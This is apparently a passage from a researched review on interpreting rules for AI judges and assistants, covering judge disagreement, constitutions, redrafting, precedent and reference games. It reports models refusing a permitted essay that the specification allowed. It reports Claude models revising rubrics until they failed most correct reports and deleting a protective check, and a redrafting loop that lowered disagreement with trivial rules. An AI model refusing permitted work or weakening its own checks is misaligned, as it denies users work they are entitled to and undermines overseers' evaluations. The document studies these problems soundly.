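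A second test used rules about an Australian republic. The researchers designed ten to sound vague but produce agreement, and ten to sound precise but produce disagreement. The simulated readers separated the two groups perfectly, while the direct ratings put them in nearly the reverse order. Because the researchers had built the cases and readers to produce this separation, the test mainly shows that precise-sounding language can mislead models asked for a direct rating.

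A more basic weakness of the simulation is that the amount of disagreement depends on the choice of model as well as on the rule. Dong and colleagues deliberately used a small model without step-by-step reasoning to play the readers, partly because reasoning tends to make the answers more alike. They also did not test whether the score predicts actual disputes, but they cite Hall and Paschal, who found that a model's clarity ratings, designed specifically for prediction-market contracts, gave some warning of which contracts would be disputed.

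### Stress-testing a whole specification

Some cases are difficult because different rules in a developer's specification favor different responses. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such cases on a large scale. They started with 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew random pairs, and had models write requests that set one value against the other. In one request, a user who must address the board in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without any caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

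Zhang and colleagues gave twelve models from four companies more than 300,000 such scenarios. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus, itself one of the twelve, wrote a scale of possible answers for each value, from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it). An automated process then matched each model's answer to a score on that scale. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger figure, and counted 1.5 or more as high. Six answers at 2 and six at 5 would give exactly 1.5. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

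They then checked five OpenAI models against the specification OpenAI published in April 2025, with three judge models deciding by majority whether each answer complied. In a random sample, all five answers broke the specification in 1.1% of scenarios. The rate was 5.1% in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, and it rose from 0.7% at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no compliant answer. The researchers describe requests for information that could be dangerous but might serve legitimate research, where a model breaks the safety rules if it helps and the rule to assume best intentions if it refuses.

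This makes disagreement a useful guide to which scenarios a drafter should read first. It is much weaker evidence that the specification is at fault, because at least one model usually complied even at the highest levels of disagreement. The researchers also counted "ambiguous" verdicts as failures, so uncertain judges may account for part of the link between disagreement and failure. The failure rate also depends heavily on how many judges must object. At the highest levels of disagreement, it rises from 9.7% to 49.4% if one objection is enough.

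Drafters who read only the scenarios with high disagreement would miss cases where models break a rule in the same way. For example, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification told them to present views from any point on the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues interpret these refusals as violations of the specification.

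### Kappa and the three judges

Zhang and colleagues also compared the three judges with each other on 5,000 responses. The three pairs agreed on 67.5%, 72.4% and 76.8% of them, an average of 72%. But judges who flagged responses at random would often agree too, and kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that works for any number of raters. On average, the judges flagged 40% of the responses. Two judges who each flagged 40% at random would both flag a response 16% of the time and both pass it 36% of the time, so they would agree 52% of the time. The real judges agreed 20 percentage points more often than that, out of a possible 48, which gives a kappa of 0.42.

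Kappa's correction for chance agreement is larger when flags are rare. If two judges agree on 95% of cases, kappa is about 0.9 when they each flag 40% of cases, but just under 0.5 when they each flag only 5%, so a kappa is hard to interpret without the flag rate.

Differences in strictness do not fully explain why the judges disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%. If Claude had only been stricter, it would have flagged everything o3 flagged plus another 12.6% of the responses, and the two would have agreed on 87.4%. They agreed on 67.5%, which means that about 10% of all the responses were flagged by o3 but passed by Claude, so no change of threshold could have reconciled the two judges.

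One of their disagreements closely resembles the one about the savings answer. A parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that would leave out evolution and climate change but still prepare the children for college. The model supplied a detailed outline without the two topics. o3 passed it because it contained no scientific falsehoods, while Claude flagged it because leaving out well-established theories made it less than factual. The specification required factual accuracy but did not settle whether a selection of true statements can violate it. Unlike in the bank case, the parent had asked for the omission and knew about it, so if the outline misled anyone, it was the children.

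### The same principles under different executors

Readers who agree about every rule can still reach different verdicts if they combine the rules differently. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, studied this using data in which people had picked the better of two answers. A model proposed principles to explain these choices, and a selection of the principles formed a "constitution". The researchers use the term "executor" for whatever turns the principles into a final choice.

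The study compared two main kinds of executor, meaning ways of applying a list of principles to choose between two answers. In the first, a judge model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the second, a model applied each principle separately, and the answer supported by more principles was chosen. Given the same principles, the two executors chose the same answer only 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

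This could happen at the bank. Suppose its constitution has three principles: do not mislead, be brief, and answer only what the customer asked. The assistant can give the savings answer or a longer reply that mentions the lost interest. An executor that counts principles would choose the savings answer, which satisfies two of the three. A judge model that gives more weight to not misleading the customer than to the other two principles combined would choose the longer reply. Neither executor has misread a principle. They disagree because nobody wrote down how much each one counts.

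The models also disagreed about single principles. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured roughly 72% of the time. But rerunning a single model on the same question gave the same result only about 81% of the time. So of the 28 disagreements in every 100 comparisons between models, some 19 or 20 might have occurred without any change of model. An overseer comparing two judges should run each twice, or she may mistake inconsistency for a difference in interpretation.

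Clifford and colleagues conclude that one can evaluate a constitution only together with its executor. Rewriting weak principles in light of examples raised agreement between the two main executors to 78%, but the margins of error overlap and much disagreement remained. For the bank, this means that a test of "do not mislead" tests the rule as one particular judge model applies it. If the bank switches to a newer judge, it needs to rerun the test even if the rule has not changed.

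### Finding the cause of a disagreement

The overseer can't tell from a high score what needs fixing. A word in the rule may be vague, two rules may conflict, a reader may have made a mistake, or the readers may want different things. Looking for mistakes first makes sense because readers can often recognise their own.

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) describes three annotators who did this. After labelling the offensive claims implied by Reddit comments, they reviewed their disagreements on 47 English comments and could see each other's answers. They had originally given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. Once they had corrected errors and accepted that some differing answers were compatible, agreement was at least 72% on every question. For example, one annotator had read a comment as criticising the Belgian police and another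 had read it as criticising the police in comparison with protesters, and both readings fitted. In most of the remaining cases, the annotators still disagreed but thought the other reading was defensible. The results may be too favourable, because the annotators were judging their own disagreements and the researchers had picked comments on which they already agreed about several basic questions.

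Calling a verdict a mistake assumes that the written rule is right. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) gave people and models the same long definitions of harmful content, one of them over 300 lines. For non-violent crime, three people were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, and three models were not unanimous on 84. The researchers examined all 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models, and attributed them to two habits of the human readers. Some readers filed a conversation under a neighbouring category. Others flagged whatever looked harmful, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without working through the definition. But a reader who flags such a threat may instead have understood the definition and think it wrong. The overseer can show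 her the relevant passage, and if she then changes her verdict, she had probably missed it.

Conflicts between rules are easier to detect, because the overseer can apply the rules one at a time. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) applied 21 principles separately to two collections of paired answers. They classed a pair as consensus if every principle with a preference favoured the same answer, as conflict if some principles favoured each answer, and as indifference if no principle favoured either. Between 15% and 20% of the pairs were conflicts. If the overseer's readers agree about each rule separately and disagree only when they have all of them, she needs to rank the rules, and a clearer definition of "mislead" won't help. If the readers are judge models, the disagreement may instead come from how they handle long lists of rules. *Aligning Judge Models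 to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that judge models' verdicts under a full set of rules are inconsistent with their verdicts under each rule separately.

Buyl and colleagues also found that the people who labelled the two collections went against a consensus of principles 29% of the time in one and 14% in the other. They call such choices arbitrary, whereas *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) would describe them as misreading or ignoring the text. Neither description quite fits these data. Buyl and colleagues chose the principles after the labelling was done, and used GPT-4o to decide which answer each principle favoured. The labellers were never given the principles, so they could hardly have misread them.

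If the readers haven't made mistakes and only one rule is involved, the two parts of the DELTA score become useful. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) similarly separated individual readers' uncertainty from the disagreement between readers, and tried a different remedy for each. When people rated the toxicity of online comments, extra context reduced individual uncertainty by 25.7% in the most uncertain tenth of cases. Guidelines from group discussion reduced disagreement by 11.2% in the tenth with the most disagreement. Providing extra context for every comment slightly increased disagreement, perhaps because some readers who had been unsure became sure of opposite judgments.

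For the savings answer, the overseer could first make sure all her readers know about the lost interest. If they still disagree, she can tell them that an omission counts as misleading when it would change the customer's decision. If their verdicts then converge, the word "misleading" was vague, and she can add that sentence to the rule. Luxi He and colleagues have developed more systematic ways to redraft rules and guide how judges read them.

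People with different values will still disagree after such a clarification, at least about what the rule ought to be. The overseer should therefore ask her readers separately what the rule prohibits and what it should prohibit, much as Dong and colleagues asked their readers to act as referees. People may still read their preferences into a rule without noticing, which pairs of cases can reveal. In the campus study, for instance, one could write two posts that celebrate an attack on a politician and differ only in the politician's party. A reader who thinks the rule permits one and prohibits the other is probably not basing that judgment on the rule.

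Comparing each reader's verdicts across many cases also helps show why readers disagree. Careless mistakes should be scattered, whereas two readers who disagree about every omission probably have different concepts or priorities. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates these sources of disagreement statistically. In its case study, much of the disagreement came from stable differences between annotators, so difficult items alone could not explain it. If the readers differ in their values, the overseer has to return to the question of whose concept counts.

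### Agreement among models

Models that agree about a rule may all have misunderstood it in the same way, rather than understood it as people do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten judge models had an average correlation of 0.21. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, n judges with an average correlation of r provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, so these ten are equivalent to only about 3.5. The correlation was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

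*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a still lower estimate of about two effective votes from nine judges. It compared judges from seven model families with 100 human labels per item on the task of deciding what follows from a sentence. Adding more judges barely helped, and a unanimous verdict was much weaker evidence than it appeared. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges applying written rubrics agreed with each other more than with human labels. They may have read the rubrics too literally, missed conventions that the human raters took for granted, or picked up the same habits in training, but the data could not distinguish between these explanations.

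Five judge models that all check only for false statements would have a disagreement of 0 on the savings answer, even if most customers would object to it. Disagreement among models is a reason to review a rule, but their agreement is weak evidence that people would read it the same way. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. At the bank, customers could judge these examples. The overseer should take some of them from replies that all the judges passed, because she would never find those by reviewing disagreements.

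## Narrowing the meaning with redrafting, reading instructions and decided cases

If readers disagree about "do not mislead" because "mislead" is vague, the overseer can tell them how to read the rule, rewrite it, or decide some of the hard cases in advance. Legal systems do all three. Judges follow conventions for reading statutes, legislatures and agencies redraft unclear ones, and courts make decisions that bind later courts. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tried reading instructions and redrafting on language models in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*.

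### Reading instructions

He and colleagues started with 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. The original rules were written for choosing between two responses, so the researchers reworded them as requirements, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged whether replies in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, complied with each rule. The judges applied all 56 rules to 1,000 conversations and the five most disputed rules to 5,000.

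The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If p is the share of judges who think that a reply complies, its entropy in bits is:

H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

This is 0 when the judges are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. Five judges cannot split evenly, so their highest possible value is 0.97, from a 3–2 split like the earlier one over the savings answer. A 4–1 split gives 0.72. The scale is close to that of the DELTA score, though entropy gives a lone dissenter slightly more weight.

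For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented on more than half of the conversations. The rule with the least agreement required a response to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", among other things, and the judges were unanimous on only 6% of conversations. Most of these conversations presumably had nothing to do with equality, so one judge may pass a recipe because it violates nobody's rights, while another may fail it because it doesn't recognise any.

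He and colleagues then gave the judges twelve instructions on how to read a rule, one at a time. They adapted the instructions from *Reading Law*, a book on legal interpretation by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner.

| Instruction | What the judge should do |
|---|---|
| Narrow | Apply the plain meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose |
| Broad | Serve the purpose of the rule, even against its literal wording |
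| Ordinary meaning | Take words in their everyday sense unless the context is technical |
| Omitted case | Leave out anything the rule neither states nor implies |
| General terms | Apply general words broadly |
| Negative implication | Treat a list as complete |
| Grammar-based | Let the structure of the sentence limit its meaning |
| Whole principle | Read the rule as a whole, not phrase by phrase |
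| Consistent usage | Give a repeated word the same meaning each time |
| Surplus meaning | Assume that every word adds something |
| Harmonisation | Prefer a reading that makes the parts compatible |
| Specific over general | Let a specific provision override a general one |

Several of these make no difference to "do not mislead the reader", because it contains no list or repeated words. The broad instruction would lead a judge to flag the savings answer, because the rule is meant to stop customers from acting on false beliefs. A judge told to treat cases the rule omits as not covered might pass it, because the rule doesn't mention omissions. The narrow instruction could lead to either verdict. A dictionary may define "mislead" as giving someone a wrong idea, which a true statement can do.

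In the experiment, at least one instruction clearly reduced disagreement for each of the five most disputed rules. The average entropy of the equality rule fell from 0.81 to 0.55 when the judges treated its list as complete. But no instruction worked best for every rule. The broad instruction reduced entropy from 0.59 to 0.40 for a rule about not making assumptions about the user, yet slightly increased it, from 0.64 to 0.66, for a rule that responses should prefer human control.

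According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that canons of interpretation can reduce uncertainty but never remove it, because they are themselves general rules that somebody has to interpret. A judge who is told to serve the purpose of the rule "do not mislead" still has to decide what that purpose is.

An overseer who doesn't say whether to read a rule narrowly or broadly leaves that to the model, and its reading may differ from one rule to the next. When the narrow and broad instructions led a judge to opposite verdicts on a conversation, He and colleagues checked which verdict matched the one the judge gave without any instruction. All five judges leaned towards the broad reading on average, but most leaned towards the narrow one on a rule about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism.

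### Redrafting

The twelve instructions also provide a test of wording, since a clear rule should produce the same verdict however a judge reads it. He and colleagues had a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, apply each rule under all twelve instructions and calculated the entropy of the twelve verdicts. They then tried to redraft the five rules with the highest entropy. Their first method was a loop:

1. A smaller model receives the rule and three conversations on which the twelve readings conflict.
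2. It writes ten new versions of the rule.
3. The judge applies each version, under all twelve instructions, to a set of difficult conversations.
4. The version with the lowest average entropy becomes the new rule. The loop ends after ten rounds, or earlier if a round improves the average by less than 0.01.

In the second method, the researchers trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning. It earned a reward for reducing disagreement and a smaller one for staying close to the original text:

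reward = 0.8 · (1 − average entropy) + 0.2 · similarity to the original wording

The best redrafts lowered average entropy for all five rules, from between 0.27 and 0.41 to below 0.10, on 5,000 conversations not used in the redrafting.

One redraft shows how this can happen. The original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the new version only forbids responses that "promote or condone" them. A recipe clearly complies with the new rule, but a strict reader could say that it breaks the old one. The rule became clearer largely because it now requires less. Seven people scored each redraft 1 if it mostly kept the original meaning, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly and 0 if they were unsure. A majority accepted this one, but its average score was only 0.43.

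The loop also turned "Your response must minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", which the seven people rated −0.86 on average. Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, so low entropy, like a low DELTA score, doesn't show that a rule is good. A loop redrafting "do not mislead" might well settle on "do not state anything false". The overseer can guard against this by deciding a few verdicts before she starts. If the savings answer must fail and a reply that explains the lost interest must pass, she can reject any redraft that changes either verdict.

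It is also unclear how much these redrafts would help a panel of different judges, because He and colleagues scored them with only one model. The equality rule caused the most disagreement among the five judges, but it was one of the most stable when the single model read it in twelve ways. The five judges were unanimous on the torture rule in about three-quarters of the conversations, but the single model's twelve readings of it often conflicted. Making a rule robust to different readings by one model may therefore do little to reduce disagreement between models.

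### Deciding cases in advance

Hart doubted that any wording could settle every case. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) retells his best-known example, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly applies to cars, which belong to the settled core of "vehicle". Bicycles, roller skates and pushchairs belong to what Hart called the penumbra, where the word alone doesn't decide and the reader has to use discretion. If the council wanted to prevent high-speed accidents, for instance, the reader can allow tricycles. Adding definitions doesn't solve the problem, because the words in them have penumbras too. But a court's decision about bicycles is a precedent for later disputes, and as precedents accumulate, new cases become easier to place among the old ones.

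A false interest rate is clearly misleading. The savings answer is a borderline case, at least among readers who disagree about it. If the overseer rules it misleading, that ruling will also bear on other replies that leave out a cost.

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), work that dates back to 2023, presents a procedure for using such rulings. For each new case, a program retrieves the 15 past cases whose texts are most similar in meaning. A person or a language model then marks each one as a precedent or not applicable. The verdicts on the chosen precedents determine the new verdict, even if the person or model would have decided differently.

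Chen and Zhang tested the procedure with 95 participants and with language models that are now old. For three Reddit communities, the participants and models decided whether moderators should keep or remove a comment. For two other groups, people who had seen toxic posts online and people who had also been targets of them, they rated the toxicity of posts from 1 to 5. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the one on record for the group. In four of the five groups, decisions made with precedents were more accurate than decisions based on the group's written guidelines, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 points for models. In the fifth, the Reddit community AmItheAsshole, neither gain was statistically significant. Chen and Zhang suspect that its moderators are lenient about unclear cases anyway, which leaves less for precedents to settle.

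Participants also gave their own verdicts after looking at the past cases. In the four groups where precedents helped, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on written rules. The gain apparently came from holding people to the past verdicts, not just from showing them relevant examples. AmItheAsshole was again the exception, where participants' own verdicts were 20 points more accurate than decisions based on written rules.

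This test somewhat favours precedents because it measures agreement with a group's recorded decisions, so a method that carries old decisions forward scores well even when those decisions were wrong. If the overseer once approved the savings answer because she didn't know about the lost interest, a system of binding precedents would repeat her mistake in every similar case. She therefore needs a way to overrule old decisions.

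Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* develops a deeper objection, that decided cases do not show how to extend them. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that she can close her account whenever she likes, but leaves out a £5 fee. This resembles the savings answer because it omits a cost, but differs from it because the cost is small. The savings case does not show which of these matters. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of reasoning from cases, acknowledged the difficulty. Any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways, so reasoning by analogy depends on criteria of relevance that must come from elsewhere. Caputo concludes that nobody can fully predict how a model trained on decided cases will handle a new one.

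Sunstein replied that general principles constrain a judge even less than analogies do. In *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 US Supreme Court decision that allowed forced sterilisation, Justice Holmes used analogies, but Sunstein argues that he was really reasoning from the public welfare, a principle so general that he could make it fit the result he preferred. Sunstein also replied that judgments about particular cases deserve priority over general theories. People with incompatible theories can still agree on such judgments. For instance, two colleagues may agree that the savings answer is misleading although one cares about the customer's money and the other about honesty. Over time, narrow principles that connect these judgments emerge.

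These replies show that principles have problems too, but they don't settle how a judge model should treat the £5 fee. Sunstein later accepted that analogy needs some theory to guide it, and Caputo recommends combining principles with decided cases and the reasons for each decision. In earlier case-based work on AI, experts picked out a feature such as the user's age, a model wrote versions of a case that differed in that feature, and people judged each version. Caputo objects that this lets the experts decide in advance which differences matter. He would let a model vary the cases freely, and ask members of the public to judge them and explain their judgments. Nobody has yet tested this proposal, and Caputo noted in his 2024 paper that a model may mostly write typical cases and miss the disputed ones.

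In a simple version of the combined method, the overseer could take the savings answer, vary the size of the omitted loss and the chance that a customer incurs it, and note where her verdict changes and why. If she writes down that a £5 fee is too small to affect most customers' decisions, later readers will have her reason as well as her verdict, and can apply that reason to new cases.

### Changes in the criteria

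The overseer's standard may change while she is deciding these cases. Users of EvalGen, an earlier tool for aligning automatic checks with people's grades, shifted their criteria as they graded, which its developers called criteria drift. This can be a sign of learning, for example when the overseer first reads a reply that mentions a fee only in its last line and has to form a view. But her earlier and later verdicts may then follow different standards, so she should grade some early replies again before she uses them as precedents or tests a judge model against them.

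A different kind of drift can occur when a model does the revising. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics made of yes-or-no checks, all of which an output must satisfy to pass. In their main experiment, judge models graded reports on the security of artificial cloud systems. The researchers had planted the weaknesses, so they knew which reports were correct. A hand-written rubric passed 97.2% of the correct reports. They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review the rubric for ambiguity and gaps. After four rounds, the revised rubric passed only 5.6% of the correct reports in one run and 11.1% in another.

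Opus had added requirements that were not in the task, mostly that a report should recommend fixes for the problems it described. This moved the rubric towards Opus's own standard for a good report. Changing the judge made little difference, since three Claude models gave nearly the same results with each version of the rubric. Long checklists are particularly vulnerable to such additions. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct outputs and the errors are independent, only about 60% of correct outputs (0.95¹⁰) will pass all ten.

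A second rubric, which Opus had revised using 36 reports labelled "pass" or "fail", went wrong in the opposite direction. It included an open-ended check of whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. Twelve reports each omitted a weakness that the rubric writers had not foreseen, and this check at first let the rubric catch all twelve. Opus then reviewed the rubric without labels and deleted the check for nearly every system, calling it vague in one of its notes. After that, the rubric caught only three of the twelve reports in one run and one in another. The bank could lose its protection against the savings answer in the same way if a model, while tidying its rubric, deleted "leaves out nothing that would change the customer's decision" and kept "contains no false statement".

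Testing with cases written by the same model did not reveal such problems. In one trial, the judge gave the intended verdict on at least 71 of 72 model-written test reports, although the rubric still failed 94% of the correct reports in the main set. The model had written the tests to the same standard as the rubric. A single revision based on the 36 labelled reports raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to more than 80%. He and colleagues' redrafting loop may have a similar weakness, because it used models from the Qwen family both to write the new rules and to judge them.

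To control revisions, Asgari and colleagues propose tracking each check's contribution. When several checks fail a flawed output, their method divides the credit equally among them, and when several fail a correct output, it divides the blame the same way. This equal split follows from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Suppose three checks fail a flawed output, and the checks are added to an empty rubric in random order. The first of the three to be added changes the verdict from pass to fail. Each is first in a third of the possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit. If only one check fails a flawed output, deleting it would let that output pass.

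These accounts showed that the models had chosen badly which checks to delete. Of the 186 they deleted, 78 had each caught a flawed report that every other check missed, and only 2 had failed a correct report.

The most reliable safeguard combined three restrictions on automatic revisions:

- A revision may not delete a check that is the only one to catch some flawed output.
- It may not add a check that fails any correct output.
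- It may not delete or rewrite a check that came from a person or from labelled examples.

This combination kept nine of ten series of revisions within five percentage points of their starting quality. In the tenth, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had rewritten a protected check so thoroughly that the software treated it as a new one. The accounts alone were not enough, because a check against a rare flaw may receive no credit if almost none of the labelled examples contain that flaw. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend at least two labelled examples of every rare flaw.

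The problem also occurred outside the artificial task. On a set of answers that people had checked for invented content, one round of review by Opus lowered the pass rate for sound answers from 71.4% to 46.4%. The combined safeguard prevented this loss. But all the revisers and judges were Claude models, so it is unclear whether other companies' models shift a rubric in the same directions.

### Precision and flexibility

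The open-ended check's results are a good reason to keep some vague language. The hand-written rubric, whose checks covered only foreseen problems, caught none of the twelve reports with an unforeseen omission. The rubric with the open-ended check caught all twelve, and none of the checks learned from labels wrongly failed a correct report.

Lawmakers sometimes leave language open on purpose, as He and colleagues point out. They cannot foresee every situation, and people who disagree may be able to vote for the same words if each can read them in their own way. Agencies and courts can deal with the resulting disputes later. Developers who train a model with written rules usually have no such institution to correct a misreading, so a vague rule is riskier in training than in law.

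OpenAI nevertheless moved towards flexibility in October 2026, when it announced *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is now organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI kept firm boundaries but retired much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A list of forbidden statements would not cover replies like the savings answer, but a model guided by honesty and the customer's interests might still avoid them. But more now depends on how a model interprets "honesty", so a developer who relies on values needs a good supply of decided cases to check the model's understanding.

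The overseer can write a precise clause for problems she knows about, such as an omitted condition that costs the customer money, and also keep "do not mislead" as a general rule for everything else. Judges should apply the clause fairly consistently. They will disagree more about the general rule, so she can have a person review replies flagged only under that rule.

### Recording the agreed concept

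Unless someone writes these decisions down, a colleague or model that later revises the rule will have no record of why the rule has its present form. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides five cards, with 45 questions in total, for people who use judge models. The questions cover what the concept is and whose values it reflects, how the user chose and validated the criteria, and what the criteria miss. They also cover whether the test set included hard cases, whether the criteria changed after the first trials, and why the user stopped refining them. The questions come from published good practice in measurement and evaluation, and the paper does not report a trial of the cards.

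The record below applies the most relevant questions to the bank. The entries for the reading instruction, the decided cases and the origin of each clause are additions based on the experiments above.

| Entry | Example for "misleading" |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide which replies reach customers without a person reading them |
| Whose concept | The compliance officer decides which conditions matter, customers show how many readers miss them, and the overseer sets the limit |
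| Rule | Flag any reply that would mislead its reader, including one that omits a condition that would change the customer's decision |
| Reading instruction | Judge a reply by what an ordinary customer would believe after reading it, not by whether each sentence is true |
| Decided cases | Savings answer: flag, because the customer could lose a year's interest. Omitted £5 closing fee: pass, because few customers would decide differently |
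| Known gaps | Very unlikely risks; fees that appear only in the last line |
| Origin of each clause | The overseer added the clause on omissions after readers disagreed about the savings answer; no model may delete or rewrite it |
| Judge | Exact model version, settings and full prompt |
| Stopping point | The miss rate for omissions and the overall false-alarm rate are both within the overseer's limits |
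| Changes and review | Date and reason for each change; repeat the decided cases every six months and whenever the judge or the account terms change |

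## Testing whether a model can settle on shared terms with a partner

A written record fixes the overseer's terms before the work starts, but people who work together also settle on terms as they go. Once the overseer has flagged the savings answer and two similar replies, she may write "another hidden cost" and expect the model to know what she means. Psychologists use a task called a reference game to study how such shorthand develops. One partner, the director, describes items so that the other, the matcher, can pick them out. The two go through the same items several times, and researchers record how the descriptions change.

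### How human partners shorten their descriptions

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, ran the experiment that many later studies copy. Two students sat on either side of an opaque screen. Each had cards showing the same 12 tangrams, which are black figures made by rearranging seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put her cards in the same order as his. They could talk as much as they liked. The researchers then reshuffled both sets and the pair started again, for a total of six rounds. The eight pairs took about 25 minutes each and made errors on only 2% of the figures.

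The game needs items without obvious names. In a pilot with pictures of common animals, many directors just said that number 4 was the zebra, which left the partners nothing to work out. A tangram could be described as an ice skater, a ballerina or a person leaning left with a tail. One director first said that a figure looked like "a person who's ice skating", with two arms stuck out in front. In the next round the director called it the person ice skating that has two arms, and from the fourth round on, "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, while their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one.

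Part of this could be because few figures are left towards the end of a round, so each needs less description. In the first round, directors did use 4.6 fewer words with each successive position. By the sixth round the drop was only 0.4 words per position, although the number of remaining figures shrank just as fast. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that by then the partners were relying on descriptions they had both accepted earlier.

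Matchers helped produce those descriptions. One director described a figure as a person carrying something like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked if he meant the guy pointing to the left. The director agreed and used her description in the next round. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite a 1964 experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer in which speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could respond, which suggests that practice alone was not enough to shorten them.

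Brennan and Clark (1996), in *Conceptual Pacts and Lexical Choice in Conversation*, used the term "conceptual pact" for a temporary agreement between particular partners to see an item in a certain way. In their experiments, people who had needed the word "loafer" to distinguish one shoe from others often kept saying "loafer" when only one shoe was left and "shoe" would have been enough. With a new partner, they were more likely to go back to "shoe". A speaker who only wanted the simplest sufficient word would have said "shoe" with either partner. The best evidence of a pact is therefore wording that depends on the partners' shared history, and the most visible sign of this dependence is that their descriptions get shorter.

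Researchers usually track four things: accuracy, words, turns and the reuse of wording. There are two common formulas for reuse:

overlap = words repeated from the previous description / words in the current description

Jaccard similarity = words that occur in both descriptions / different words that occur in either

Suppose a director calls a basket "scary rodent, round ears" in one round and "scary rodent" in the next. Both words in the second description appeared in the first, so the overlap is 2/2, or 1. The Jaccard similarity is only 2/4, or 0.5, because it also counts the two dropped words. A director who repeats a 50-word description word for word scores 1 on both measures. Reuse is therefore hard to interpret without the word count, and shorter descriptions are little evidence of a pact if accuracy falls too. A pair that has formed pacts should use fewer words and turns, keep much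 of its earlier wording and make no more mistakes than before.

### Whether shared terms carry over to new items

An overseer wants the model to sort replies that neither of them has seen, so a name for one figure is of limited use. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreed terms apply beyond the items the partners discussed. They recruited 163 pairs and analysed the 151 that finished. Each participant first described 20 tangrams alone. The partners then played a reference game with ten others, five of which were targets in every block and five only once. Finally, they described the original 20 again, without feedback.

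The researchers had chosen the tangrams in groups of three that looked alike, but only one from each group appeared in the game. Three might all resemble someone walking, for example. If the partners had settled on "man" for the one in the game, they could extend the word to the other two, but they would have no reason to if it worked like a proper name.

After the game, partners described the undiscussed figures more similarly than before. The cosine similarity between their descriptions, calculated from a language model's vectors, rose by about 0.03 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Participants were also more likely to describe a new figure as they had described one in the game if the two looked very similar. It is less certain that repeated discussion caused the gain. The gain seemed larger for figures that resembled the repeated targets than for those that resembled the other targets,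 but the 95% interval for this difference included zero. Human pacts therefore seem to carry over only a little, and mostly to similar figures. If the overseer and a colleague agree about the savings answer, that may help them agree about a bond with a similar penalty, but it may help much less with a reply on transfer times.

### Models as directors and matchers

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, tested people and large vision-language models (LVLMs), which accept images as well as text, as both director and matcher. The director saw pictures of 12 baskets in a target order. The matcher saw the same baskets and four extra ones, so that the last choice would not be trivial. The partners typed freely to each other and kept their roles for four rounds. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its step-by-step reasoning switched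 off so that it would answer at conversational speed. It could see everything the partners had written, and its instructions included advice on being concise. In all, 89 pairs completed the task.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points |
| Model | Model | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| Model | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points |
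| Person | Model | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |

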